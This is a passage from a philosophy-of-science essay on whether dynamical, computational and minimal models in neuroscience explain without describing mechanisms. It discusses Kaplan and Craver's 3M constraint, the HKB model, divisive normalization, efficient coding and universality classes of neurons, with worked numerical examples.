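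According to Kaplan and Craver, the HKB model describes the switch compactly but doesn't explain it. The model relates relative phase to speed, and both are aspects of the behaviour. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, agrees that φ and b/a refer to observable features of the coordination, not to the nerves and muscles behind it. The straight line for mental rotation was similar, since it related a time to an angle.

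The comparison understates what the HKB model offers in one respect. The table shows that the fingers should recover more slowly from a small push as they approach the speed at which they switch. This prediction follows from how the equation models the switch, not from a report that people switch at high speed, and it gives experimenters something new to measure.

### Receptive fields as a difference of two curves

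Kaplan and Craver's other example comes from vision. A ganglion cell in the retina responds to light in one small patch of the visual field, which is the cell's receptive field. Many such cells fire more when light falls in the middle of the patch and less when it falls in the surrounding ring. In 1965 Robert Rodieck described this pattern by subtracting a wide bell-shaped curve from a narrow one. If both curves are Gaussian, the effect of a point of light at distance r from the middle is

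S(r) = (A_c / πr_c²) exp(−r²/r_c²) − (A_s / πr_s²) exp(−r²/r_s²)

where A_c and A_s are the total strengths of the centre and the surround, and r_c and r_s are their widths.

With strengths of 100 and 80 and widths of 1 and 3, adding up the effects over a round spot of light gives a response of 55 for a radius of 1, 69 for 2, 34 for 4 and 21 for 6. A larger spot can therefore produce a weaker response even though it delivers more light, as happens in many of these cells.

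Kaplan and Craver object that this difference-of-Gaussians model uses its two curves because their difference has the right shape. The formula does not specify which cells add the light up and which subtract it, or whether separate cells do the two jobs. To satisfy 3M, a modeller would have to match the narrow curve to the direct route from the light receptors through the bipolar cells. At least part of the wide curve would have to match the horizontal cells, which collect signals over a larger area, and the minus sign would have to stand for their inhibition of the direct route.

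Setting A_s to zero in the formula raises the response to the largest spot from 21 to 100, but without the match nobody knows which drug or injury would do the same in an eye. If the horizontal cells supply the whole surround, blocking them should have this effect.

### Why prediction is not enough

The case for 3M, which draws on Craver's earlier paper, comes down to four premises:

1. A model can predict a phenomenon accurately without explaining it.
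2. An explanation also supports control, because it shows how the phenomenon would change, or fail to occur, if someone intervened.
3. Only a model that represents causal structure can support control.
4. The causal structure behind a cognitive or neural capacity is a mechanism.

So a model explains such a capacity only if it represents the mechanism. Kaplan and Craver hold that a model in neuroscience explains only to the extent that it shows how a mechanism's causes work, though it need not show this clearly.

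The dynamicists Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, hold that a model is enough to explain a phenomenon if it describes the observations accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Kaplan and Craver call this "predictivism", and the familiar objection is that a barometer predicts storms without explaining them. But the barometer fails Chemero and Silberstein's second condition, because no storm follows if someone pushes the needle down by hand. The HKB model does better on this condition. As Zednik points out, if someone knocks a finger out of rhythm, one can calculate which pattern the fingers will return to and how long it will take.

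Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, compare dynamical explanation to covering-law explanation. A dynamical explanation shows that one could have predicted a phenomenon from local conditions and law-like principles, which also cover unobserved cases. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel (1998) argued that some dynamical models fit the covering-law account better than the mechanistic one, though he considered them a valuable complement to mechanistic explanations.

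This defence faces the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. If a person's fingers stay in antiphase despite small disturbances, b/a must be above 1/4, so one can deduce that the fingers are moving slowly. This deduction is as good as the one from speed to pattern, but the fingers are not slow because they are in antiphase. To deny that the deduction is an explanation, a dynamicist has to say that speed causes the switch and not the other way round. Van Eck (2018) accepts that prediction isn't enough for explanation, and argues that some purely dynamical models explain because they are causal models, even though they describe no mechanism.

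### How much control does an explanation need?

That position depends mainly on the premises about control and causes. Craver defends the link between explanation and control by pointing out that a phenomenal model only summarises relations, whereas an explanation shows why they hold and so when they might fail. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees as indirect evidence. Povinelli gave seven chimpanzees a clear tube that held a peanut beside a trap in the floor. Three learned to avoid the trap by pushing the peanut out with a stick from the far side. They kept using the far side even after he turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless. Craver concludes that an animal that notices only regularities among visible events is helpless after a small change to the system.

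The experiment supports the weaker claim that control improves as generalisations become more invariant, in Woodward's sense. A generalisation can become more invariant without describing hidden parts. To do better, a chimpanzee would need to know that a peanut falls through a hole only when the hole is underneath it. This generalisation is about visible things, and it holds under more changes than the rule about the far side.

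The HKB model already gives an experimenter some control over the movement. Changing the speed changes the pattern, so by Woodward's standard, speed is a cause of the switch. Chemero and Silberstein discuss a variant of the task for two people. Olivier Oullier and colleagues had pairs sit facing each other and each move a finger up and down at a comfortable rate, with their eyes closed, then open, then closed again. Other trials used the reverse order. The fingers fell into step whenever the eyes were open and drifted out of step whenever they were closed. Chemero and Silberstein say that the dynamical model can leave out how light reaches the retina and how signals reach the muscles. It treats the two fingers as coupled if and only if the eyes are open.

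We can't use the two-person model to predict what would happen if each person saw the other's finger on a screen with a half-second delay, or if a drug slowed one person's nerves. We also can't use the one-person model to predict what damage to the motor cortex would do. Zednik adds that the equation doesn't specify which systems it applies to. It works for fingers because moving fingers behave like coupled oscillators, which we have to learn from another source.

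These gaps show that a mechanistic model would explain more than the HKB model, but not that the HKB model explains nothing. Craver himself grants that phenomenal models usually answer some questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The argument from control therefore supports ranking models by how much they explain, whereas 3M divides them into those that explain and those that merely describe.

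Kaplan and Craver can best defend the line by separating two things one might want explained. The equation helps explain why a person's fingers switched at a particular moment: they were moving too fast for antiphase to remain stable. It does much less to explain why people have such a threshold at all. If the phenomenon is the general pattern, an equation that states the pattern cannot explain it. This seems right for the existence of the switch, but it is less convincing for the slow recovery beforehand, since both follow from the same loss of stability in the equation.

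### Causes without mechanisms

A dynamicist who accepts that explanations need causes can still deny that the causes must form a mechanism. Craver allowed for this in 2006, when he wrote that perhaps not all explanations are mechanistic. Stepp and colleagues give the example of circadian rhythms, where the same facts seem open to either a mechanistic or a dynamical explanation.

In fruit flies, biologists have traced such a rhythm to a gene called *per*. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA and uses the copy to make a protein. The protein builds up, enters the nucleus and blocks the gene. As it breaks down, the gene becomes active again. The protein's level lags that of the RNA by about eight hours. This is a mechanistic explanation of the ordinary kind. Stepp and colleagues propose a pair of equations instead:

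dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y(t − τ))

Here x is the cycle of light and dark, y is the organism's own rhythm, k is the strength of the coupling and τ is a delay. The term in brackets is the difference between the light now and the organism's state a time τ ago. When the two match, this term is zero, and the organism's present state matches what the light will be a time τ from now. The organism can therefore anticipate dawn without any internal model of the day. In a simulation with constant darkness instead of the light cycle, the rhythm dies away gradually or abruptly, depending on k. Real rhythms in plants, bacteria and birds also fade in both ways.

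The simulation shows that a system of this general type could keep a daily rhythm. Stepp and colleagues built it from the equations for a spring and for a chaotic oscillator and did not fit it to measurements from any of these organisms, so it is what Craver calls a how-possibly model. They also compare τ to delays such as the time it takes to make the protein. If that is what τ stands for in a fly, one term in the equations maps onto a stage in the mechanism, and the example no longer shows that a model can explain without such a mapping.

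Their other argument is that good dynamical models unify. The HKB model becomes more general if one adds a term δ for a difference between the two limbs and another for random noise:

dφ/dt = δ − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ + noise

With a at 1, b at 0.5, δ at 0.3 and no noise, the stable in-phase pattern shifts from 0 to about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, so one limb runs slightly ahead of the other. Researchers have used extensions of this equation to study handedness, speech, attention, coordination between people, and the joint activity of brain areas.

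A mechanist can reply that an equation that fits many phenomena still only describes them. But the equation's wide application is evidence against any explanation of the switch that relies on something peculiar to fingers. Some philosophers go further and hold that a model can explain a phenomenon by showing that the particular parts involved make no difference to it.

### Trivial when weak, false when strong?

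How much 3M rules out depends on how much of a model has to map onto a mechanism. On the weak reading, one mapped variable and one mapped dependency are enough, and the HKB model appears to meet that standard. Fingers are parts of the person performing the task, φ is a relation between their movements, and the speed of those movements causes the switch. If the weak reading is correct, 3M gives no reason to reject the model that Kaplan and Craver used it against.

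Kaplan and Craver could reply that φ and speed belong to the phenomenon, and that 3M requires variables that describe what lies behind it. This restores some of the constraint's force, but whether a model passes then depends on where one draws the boundary of the phenomenon. When two people coordinate their finger movements, the phenomenon is the relation between their fingers. The model also includes the condition that their eyes are open, which belongs to the causal path from one person's finger to the other's and not to that relation. The model therefore seems to pass, although it is as abstract as the model for one person.

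On the strong reading, every variable and dependency in a model must map onto the mechanism. This would exclude models Kaplan and Craver want to keep. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations combine several small currents into one "leakage" term, and the variables n, m and h fit the channels only imperfectly, so the equations would fail this test even with everything biologists now know about the membrane.

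A more sensible rule would require a mapping only for the terms that produce the answer to the question being asked. For the timing of the sodium current, these terms are m and h. They had no known mapping in 1952, so the equations did not then explain the timing, although they did explain how changing conductances produce the shape of the pulse. For the switch between finger patterns, the terms are a and b, and the HKB model alone does not map either to anything known about the nervous system. This rule agrees with Kaplan and Craver's verdicts without being trivial. But it assumes that whatever produces the answer must be a part or activity of a mechanism, which the dynamicists deny, so it cannot be used as an argument against them.

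### The neural field model

Kaplan and Craver also took Kelso's later work as a sign that leading dynamicists had come to recognise the importance of mechanisms. After 1985 he and his colleagues looked for the neural basis of the finger switch, and in 1998 Viktor Jirsa, Armin Fuchs and Kelso connected the switch to a **neural field model**, which describes the activity of populations of nerve cells spread over the cortex.

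Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, reject this reading. The model treats the cortex as a continuous sheet, simplified to a closed line, in which electrical waves and the pulses that cells send out give rise to each other. Three regions of the sheet connect to the rest of the body or the outside world. Sounds drive the auditory region, the motor region drives the finger, and the finger's movement drives a sensorimotor region. The modellers compared the sheet's behaviour with magnetic recordings from people who moved a finger to a rhythmic sound. The model yields an equation for relative phase of the same general form as the HKB model.

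Lamb and Chemero regard the neural field model as another dynamical model, at a smaller scale. They say that a mechanistic model must divide a system into separate components whose interactions are linear or nearly so. In the neural field model, each region depends so heavily on the others that nobody can define its behaviour in isolation, and the pattern of the whole constrains what the regions do.

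Their definition is much narrower than 3M. Kaplan and Craver require variables to map onto components and dependencies onto causal relations, but they don't require the relations to be linear. Three regions of cortex with known inputs and outputs meet that requirement reasonably well. Dynamical models can also meet it, since differential equations can describe mechanisms. Zednik finds that they do so in models of how infants reach for hidden objects and how a simple simulated agent tells shapes apart, and Kaplan argues in *Moving parts* that dynamical explanations are naturally seen as mechanistic.

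So Kaplan and Craver are probably right about the neural field model, but this does little to support their case against the HKB model. Physicists can explain the law of the pendulum and still use it to explain how a particular pendulum swings. Chemero and Silberstein had already accepted that one system can have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation, neither more fundamental than the other. Kelso's interest in the cortex is compatible with that view, but equally compatible with the view that the HKB equation only ever described what needed explaining. Craver himself had warned in 2006 that the history of how scientists treat their models cannot settle which models ought to count as explanations.

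## Computational and functional models that leave out the parts

Many models in cognitive science describe what happens inside a person but not which parts do it. A psychologist may propose that people search their memory one item at a time, and a neuroscientist may propose that a circuit divides one signal by another. Neither proposal mentions a particular cell or molecule. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model is unfinished until someone finds the parts or can be complete without them.

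### Functional analyses as mechanism sketches

**Functional analysis** is Cummins's name for explaining a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities, organised like the steps of a program. Weiskopf recounts one of Cummins's examples in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*. An afterimage seen against a wall seems to shrink as the person approaches the wall. Cummins explains this with three simpler capacities: registering the size of an image on the retina, judging the distance of a surface, and computing an apparent size from the two. An afterimage that spans 5 degrees should therefore look about 17 centimetres wide on a wall 2 metres away, and about 9 centimetres wide from 1 metre. The analysis doesn't specify which parts of the brain do any of this.

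Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. Piccinini's summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, calls them "elliptical mechanistic explanations". On this view, psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms, but psychologists omit some of the structure. Filling in that structure turns the analysis into a full mechanistic explanation.

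Piccinini and Craver's main reason is that many programs can produce the same behaviour. Networks A and B, for example, both detect disagreement, one by adding the inputs and the other by subtracting them. Piccinini and Craver argue that if the steps in an analysis need not correspond to anything the parts do, nothing distinguishes the steps a system actually takes from steps it might have taken.

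But psychologists can often tell programs apart without looking at the parts. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) discusses an experiment by Saul Sternberg that Lawrence Shapiro had used against Piccinini and Craver. Sternberg showed people a list of digits, waited, showed them a test digit and asked whether it had been on the list. With a five-digit list, someone who checks the digits in order and stops at a match makes three comparisons on average when the test digit is on the list, and five when it isn't, so "yes" answers should be faster. Someone who always checks the whole list makes five comparisons either way. Sternberg found that both answers took equally long and concluded that people check the whole list.

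Rumana concedes that this explains why "yes" answers are not faster than "no" answers, and that adding the nerve cells involved would not improve the explanation. Rumana also concedes that a type of behaviour may depend on the same steps in different people even if their parts differ. On Rumana's account, the mechanism sketch argument works only for a complete explanation of a single event, such as one person's answer on one trial, because everything that made a difference to any aspect of that event is relevant, including the cells. This is a large concession, because psychologists usually want to explain differences between conditions, and to explain them for people in general.

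Even the restricted argument may fail if functional analysis also describes something outside the person. In Sternberg's experiment, whether "yes" is correct depends on which digits were on the list and what the instructions meant. Rumana argues that if these facts hold independently of any mechanism in the participant, an analysis of how people answer *correctly* covers more than a mechanism. Someone who thinks a task is just whatever a mechanism does, or evolved to do, can reject this.

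### Cognitive models whose parts are not neural parts

Weiskopf defends models that are closer to mechanistic ones than Cummins's analyses are. His **cognitive models** have components, such as representations, processes and limited resources, that causally affect one another. But these components need not correspond to distinct parts of the brain.

One of his examples is ALCOVE, which John Kruschke published in 1992. The model sorts things into categories by comparing them with remembered examples. In a simplified version, the distance between a new item and a remembered one is

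d = w₁|x₁ − m₁| + w₂|x₂ − m₂|

where x₁ and x₂ are the new item's size and colour, m₁ and m₂ are those of the remembered item, and w₁ and w₂ are the amounts of attention paid to size and colour. The similarity of the two items is exp(−d), and the probability of choosing a category is its share of the total similarity.

Let small be 0 and large 1, and let white be 0 and black 1. Someone who remembers a small black cat and a large white dog now sees a small white animal. If both weights are 1, the animal is at a distance of 1 from each memory, and the probability of "cat" is 50 per cent. If attention shifts towards size, so that w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 0.5, the distance is 0.5 from the cat and 1.5 from the dog, and the probability of "cat" rises to 73 per cent.

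The model treats attention as a gate at a particular stage of processing, but there may be no corresponding place in the brain. Weiskopf calls this functional abstraction, which means dividing a system by what its components do, even where this cuts across its physical divisions. Modellers also treat many things as one. In Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's model of sentence comprehension, for example, a single limited quantity stands for neurotransmitters, metabolic support and the connections between cells.

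Some models include fictional components. JIM, a model of object recognition by John Hummel and Irving Biederman, represents objects as arrangements of simple solid shapes. It marks which features belong together by making the units that represent them fire at the same moment. To do this, it uses special links that carry signals infinitely fast, which Hummel and Biederman knew was physically impossible.

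These examples differ because **abstraction** leaves details out, while **idealisation** puts in something known to be false. ALCOVE leaves out where attention is located in the brain, and someone could add that location if it has one. JIM's infinitely fast links don't exist in the brain, so someone would have to replace them with whatever really synchronises the cells. JIM may still explain how people recognise a shape, given that cells fire together, but it can't explain how the cells synchronise.

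Weiskopf argues that cognitive models can meet the norms Craver set for mechanistic ones. Craver asks how strong the evidence for a model is and how completely and accurately it represents the system. Both questions apply to ALCOVE. In a rival model, SUSTAIN, people can store averages of several examples as well as individual ones, and psychologists test this difference largely through behaviour. Weiskopf adds that one can manipulate such models by running them as programs and damaging them artificially, but this only shows what a model implies. His better evidence is that experimenters can manipulate people's attention, for instance with rewards or distractions, and see whether their judgements change as the model predicts.

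In his blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Weiskopf argued that a psychological model can be complete without any mapping onto a neural one. Piccinini replied in the comments that leaving out spatial relations is one abstraction among many, and only makes a mechanistic model more of a sketch. Weiskopf answered that a model isn't a sketch of something it was never meant to depict. He also warned that if any scattered pattern of brain activity can count as a part, calling an explanation mechanistic means very little.

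This dispute is partly about how broadly to use the word "part". Whichever usage one prefers, the evidence that ALCOVE's attention weights describe something real is that experimenters can detect the effects of people's attention in several ways and change them. Another commenter raised the more substantial difficulty that a modeller cannot know in advance that spatial detail is irrelevant. The things that carry out two functions must be able to interact, which restricts where they can be. This gives psychologists a reason to be interested in the brain, but it doesn't follow that their models explain nothing until they are.

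### Divisive normalization

Neuroscientists also use models that leave out the parts, even when they know much about them. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) discusses a case from the primary visual cortex, where simple cells respond strongly to a bar at a particular orientation. Hubel and Wiesel thought that such a cell adds up the signals that reach it from the eye. But when a horizontal bar overlaps a vertical one, a cell that prefers vertical bars responds less than it does to the vertical bar alone. Simple addition cannot explain this, because the horizontal bar should make no difference to the cell's input.

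David Heeger proposed in 1992 that the activity of the surrounding population divides each cell's response:

Rᵢ = Eᵢ / (σ² + ΣE)

This operation is called **divisive normalization**. Eᵢ is the cell's drive, the response it would have without the division. ΣE is the sum of the drives of all cells in the local population, and σ² is a constant that determines how soon the response levels off as contrast rises.

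Suppose four cells prefer vertical, horizontal and the two diagonal orientations, and a vertical bar at 10 per cent contrast gives the vertical cell a drive of 1, each diagonal cell 0.5 and the horizontal cell 0. Drive grows with the square of contrast, so at 50 per cent contrast each drive is 25 times as large. Let σ² be 2, and assume the drives from two bars add.

| Contrast | Vertical cell's drive | Sum of drives | Vertical cell's response | Each diagonal cell's response | Vertical cell's response with a horizontal bar added |
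|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The vertical cell's response less than doubles even though its drive grows 25-fold. The horizontal bar lowers the response because it doubles the sum in the denominator without adding to the cell's drive.

The table also shows that, with the division, the vertical cell responds twice as strongly as a diagonal one at both contrasts, so the pattern of responses indicates the bar's orientation however bright or faint the bar is. Without the division, cells with a maximum response of, say, 10 would lose this information at 50 per cent contrast, because the vertical and diagonal cells would have drives of 25 and 12.5 and both would respond at 10.

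A mechanist might read the equation as a sketch of a mechanism, in which ΣE stands for inhibition by neighbouring cells. In 1994, Matteo Carandini and Heeger tried to fill in this sketch by showing that one type of inhibition, which makes a cell's membrane leakier, could produce the responses the equation describes. But when experimenters blocked the chemical GABA, on which this inhibition depends, the horizontal bar still suppressed the response.

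Carandini and Heeger kept the equation, and in 2012 they called normalization a *canonical neural computation*, an operation that the brain performs in many places and by different means. The equation fits responses in the retina, in hearing, in attention and in invertebrates' sense of smell. Some of these circuits seem to use inhibition, and others seem to weaken the connections between cells. Chirimuuta concludes that these circuits share the computation, and that studying any one mechanism more closely would not reveal this.

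The failed experiment supports Chirimuuta in one respect, since an equation may give a cell's response to every stimulus correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if someone interfered with the circuit. But a mechanist can reply that a cell's response does depend on something that tracks the activity around it, and that even a very abstract description of that dependence describes a mechanism. Chirimuuta grants that one could classify the model this way, but objects that doing so overlooks why neuroscientists find normalization in so many places.

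### What efficient coding explains

Chirimuuta answers that question with an **efficient-coding explanation**, which accounts for a feature of a neural circuit by showing how it helps the circuit transmit information. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be alike, so a computer can store the picture in a much smaller file than one that lists every point. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that early vision removes similar redundancy. A high-contrast part of a scene drives many cells strongly at once, so one cell's response partly predicts its neighbours'. Normalization divides each cell's response by the activity of the population, which removes much of what the responses share. Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli found in simulations in 2001 that normalization makes the signals of cells in vision and hearing more independent of one another.

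Circuits built in different ways may all perform normalization because it solves a similar problem in each. This explanation is strongest where researchers can identify the problem in each circuit. Carandini and Heeger don't think normalization has the same broad role everywhere, so we can't assume that a benefit found in the visual cortex explains why the same equation applies to an insect's sense of smell.

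Some process must also turn an advantage into a feature of the circuit. Chirimuuta assumes that evolution, development or short-term adaptation tends to improve neural codes, though she doesn't think an efficient-coding explanation has to specify the process. Martin Wainwright and colleagues reported experimental evidence in 2001 that the way early vision reduces redundancy depends on the statistics of images and can adapt over short periods. If so, changing the images changes the code, which makes the images a cause under Woodward's theory.

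Chirimuuta compares this to the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate causes, which operate within an organism now, and ultimate causes, which lie in its history. The inhibition of a cell is a proximate cause of its weak response. An ultimate cause of the circuit's having this property may be that normalization benefited earlier generations, or the animal itself earlier in its life. The two explanations answer different questions, so neither replaces the other. Efficient coding is therefore good evidence against Kaplan's 2011 claim that computational explanation in neuroscience is a kind of mechanistic explanation, but not against the view that mechanisms explain how a circuit works.

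### The Gabor model

Chirimuuta's other main example has no term that even looks like inhibition. A simple cell's receptive field typically contains a few parallel stripes in which light alternately raises and lowers the response. Neuroscientists describe it with a **Gabor function**, a wave that fades out in all directions. Across the stripes it has the form

g(x) = K exp(−x²/2a²) cos(2πUx + P)

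where a sets the width of the patch, P the position of the stripes and K the overall strength. U is the number of cycles per degree of vision, and each cycle consists of one stripe that raises the response and one that lowers it. None of these four quantities stands for a cell or a connection, so the model fails the 3M constraint and Kaplan would presumably call it phenomenal.

But the function has a useful property. A cell that responds only to a very small patch gives precise information about where something is, but little about how finely striped it is. For any receptive field, the uncertainty about position, Δx, and about spatial frequency, Δu, obey

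Δx · Δu ≥ 1/4π ≈ 0.08

Complex-valued Gabor functions reach this minimum. When a is 1 degree, the uncertainty is about 0.71 degrees in position and 0.11 cycles per degree in spatial frequency. Halving a halves the uncertainty in position and doubles the uncertainty in frequency. In 1985 John Daugman proposed that simple cells have receptive fields of this form because they are an efficient way to encode both position and spatial frequency.

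This lets Chirimuuta answer one of Woodward's "what if" questions. If the visual cortex had no use for spatial frequency, its receptive fields should differ, because they would only need to minimise uncertainty about position. This answer assumes that some process adapts receptive fields to what the animal needs. The inequality may account for the general shape of these fields but not for their size, because Gabor functions of every width reach the same minimum.

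Kaplan and Craver could fairly insist that the formula alone is only a description, like the difference of two curves used to model cells in the retina. The explanation combines the formula with a theorem about information and a claim about what the cortex needs. A model can therefore be phenomenal as an account of how a circuit works and still be essential to explaining why it works that way.

### Are more details better?

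Kaplan wrote in 2011 that, other things being equal, a model explains a phenomenon better the more accurate and detailed it is. He accepted that incomplete models can explain, but he gave only practical reasons for leaving out a detail, which were that it is unknown or makes the model too hard to compute. Chirimuuta called this assumption "More Details the Better". On her reading, Kaplan treats every omission as a compromise, but she argued that modellers often omit details in order to explain. Adding the cellular details of the retina to the normalization equation may make it a better model of the retina, but the equation would no longer describe what the retina and the auditory cortex have in common.

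According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies ever holding the view that critics attribute to him. In their 2020 restatement, he and Kaplan require only relevant details, and they make relevance depend on the contrast being explained. For example, mentioning the poison is enough to explain why Socrates died rather than lived. The size of the cup made no difference to whether he died, although it might help explain why he took two gulps rather than one.

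Craver and Kaplan also hold that phenomena such as working memory have many features, and that explaining such a phenomenon fully means explaining each of them. Sternberg's account may therefore completely explain why "yes" answers are not faster and still be a small part of an explanation of memory. This reasonably reconciles complete explanations with further progress, but it makes the word "sketch" misleading for Sternberg's account, because the remaining work is to explain a different feature of memory.

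Arnon Levy and Bechtel go further and argue that abstraction can improve a mechanistic explanation, because it shows which features of the organisation matter. An example is the feed-forward loop, a pattern found in gene regulation. A protein X switches on the gene for a protein Y, and another gene, Z, is on only while X is active and Y is present. Suppose Y takes five minutes to build up. If X is active for three minutes, Z never comes on. If X is active for ten, Z comes on after five and goes off when X does. Brief signals therefore don't turn Z on, and the chemistry of X and Y matters here only because it determines the delay. This explanation leaves out nearly everything about the parts, but it still describes parts and how they affect one another, so a mechanist can reject the claim that more details are better.

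The 2020 restatement removes most of the disagreement about omitting details. It doesn't settle the disagreement about efficient coding, because the need to encode both position and spatial frequency, which the Gabor model adds, is a fact about what the circuit is for, not a detail of its mechanism. It also doesn't resolve Weiskopf's objection, because he denies that a component of a cognitive model has to be a part of a mechanism.

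### What explains, and the model that conveys it

Some mechanists say that a dynamical or computational model explains by conveying information about a mechanism, whatever form the model takes. Hochstein traces this claim to a distinction in Craver's work. People may say that a cut brake line explains a car crash, that a written report of the cut line explains it, or that an investigator explains it to a jury. Craver treats these as three modes of explanation and holds that the report is good only if it correctly describes what happened to the car. Bechtel has objected that "mechanisms do not explain themselves", since explaining is something people do. Hochstein considers this mostly a disagreement about terms, because both sides distinguish the mechanism from descriptions of it.

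Rumana separates kinds of explanation that differ in what they represent from kinds that differ in how they represent it. A differential equation and a labelled diagram can represent the same nerve cells, so an explanation that uses an equation may still be mechanistic. But the distinction does not help mechanists with explanations that represent something other than the cells, such as efficient-coding explanations that appeal to the statistics of natural images.

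Hochstein uses the same distinction against the 3M constraint. A single model need not explain a phenomenon better by representing more of its mechanism, even if people explain the phenomenon better when they know more about the mechanism. Different features of a mechanism may need models that simplify in incompatible ways. In an example Weiskopf takes from Paul Teller, physicists treat water as a continuous fluid to explain waves and as separate particles to explain diffusion. Adding particles could not improve the wave model, because that model depends on treating water as continuous.

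Hochstein therefore proposes that a mechanistic explanation may be distributed across several models, each inaccurate in its own way. An explanation of how a cell in the visual cortex responds might combine Heeger's equation with a model of the cell's membrane and a map of its inputs. This fits scientific practice better than the demand that every explanatory model map onto the mechanism. But the proposal needs a rule for which models belong to the explanation. Otherwise, Ptolemy's circles could count as part of the explanation of planetary motion, alongside Newton's laws. One plausible rule is that scientists must know which questions they can reliably use each model to answer, and why its false assumptions don't undermine those answers. The wave model meets this rule because physicists can show that individual molecules make almost no difference to a wave much longer than the distance between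 them.

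## Explanations that hold whatever the parts are

Physicists can show why the details of individual molecules make no difference to how a long wave behaves. Some philosophers think that showing this can explain why things with very different parts behave alike, as well as justify a simplification. Kaplan and Craver still expect an explanatory model to describe some parts of a mechanism. If many different mechanisms show the same behaviour, they may have no parts in common for a model to describe.

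### Minimal models

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice set out one such view in 2014. They call a highly simplified model a **minimal model** if it explains why systems that differ in detail behave alike. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of fluid flow, which Povich (2018) describes in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. Each particle on a hexagonal grid has one of six directions and moves one grid point in that direction at each time step. When particles collide and their momenta add up to zero, their directions turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid works like this, but the overall motion closely resembles that of a real fluid when averaged over thousands of particles and steps. In a pipe, for instance, the speed falls along a parabola from the middle to the walls, as it does in a real fluid that flows smoothly.

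Physicists speak of **universality** when systems that differ on a small scale behave alike on a large one. Batterman and Rice explain universality with a method called the renormalization group. For example, a physicist might start with a square grid of 4,096 particles, each with a spin that points up or down. She divides the grid into blocks of four and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of the four did, or a random way if they were evenly split. She then shrinks the grid so that neighbouring spins are as far apart as before. This leaves 1,024 spins, and a second round leaves 256. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, spins are correlated over such long distances that this averaging preserves the large-scale behaviour. After many rounds, some systems that began very differently reach the same fixed point, a state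 that further averaging doesn't change. These systems form a **universality class**.

The fluids in the same class as the lattice gas share three features. Each particle influences only its neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. Batterman and Rice argue that the lattice gas explains how fluids flow because physicists can say why fluids need these features to flow as they do, why all the other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share the features. They deny that representing the features correctly makes it an explanation.

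Their other example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female. Parents who tend to have sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same reasoning applies if females are scarce. More generally, if an average son costs C_M to raise and an average daughter costs C_F, the share of daughters settles at

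C_M / (C_M + C_F)

Fisher's argument predicts that half of offspring will be daughters if sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, and two thirds if sons take twice as much. The argument leaves out how a species finds mates and what determines the sex of its young. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later defence of minimal models, argues more generally that modellers often look for a model in the same universality class as the real systems, rather than for causes or mechanisms that those systems share.

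### One equation for many kinds of neuron

Ross (2015) argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that neuroscientists use minimal models too. In 1948 Alan Hodgkin injected currents of various strengths into single nerve cells from crabs and sorted the cells into three classes. Class I neurons start to fire at a very low rate, which rises smoothly with the current. Class II neurons need a larger current to start, and then fire at a fairly high rate that hardly changes as the current increases. Class III neurons cannot keep firing.

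Biologists have since found class I neurons in crustaceans, in the rat hippocampus and throughout the mammalian cortex, where most neurons belong to this class. The ion channels in these cells vary widely. There are over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen types of channel. Why do such different cells respond to current in the same way?

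The explanation starts from detailed models of individual neurons. Modellers group each model's variables by speed and effect, which leaves three: the voltage, a variable that drives it up and another that brings it back down. The variable that drives the voltage up changes so fast that they replace it with the value it is about to reach. With two variables left, they can draw the neuron's state as a point moving on a plane. The point travels around a loop each time the neuron fires.

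While the current is low, two places on this loop matter. One is the resting state, to which the neuron returns after a small disturbance, and the other is the threshold for firing. As the current rises, the two move together, meet and vanish. After that, nothing stops the point from going around the loop again and again. Mathematicians call this change a saddle-node bifurcation on an invariant circle, and all class I models show it. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that near this bifurcation, a change of variables turns every such model into the same equation:

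θ' = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position on the loop, θ' is the rate at which θ changes, and r represents the current, measured from the level at which steady firing begins. The equation is easier to solve with x = tan(θ/2). Since 1 − cos θ = 2 sin²(θ/2) and 1 + cos θ = 2 cos²(θ/2), it becomes

x' = x² + r

If r is −0.01, x' is zero at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. The lower value is the resting state, because x returns to it after a small push. The upper value is the threshold: if a push takes x past 0.1, x keeps growing and the neuron fires once. At r = 0 the two values merge. When r is positive, x' is never zero, and x runs from −∞ to ∞, which is one full trip around the loop, in a time of

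∫ dx / (x² + r) = π/√r

The firing rate is therefore √r/π, and quadrupling r doubles it.

| r | Time between spikes | Firing rate | Share of that time with x between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.4 | 0.032 | 94% |
| 0.04 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 87% |
| 0.16 | 7.9 | 0.127 | 76% |

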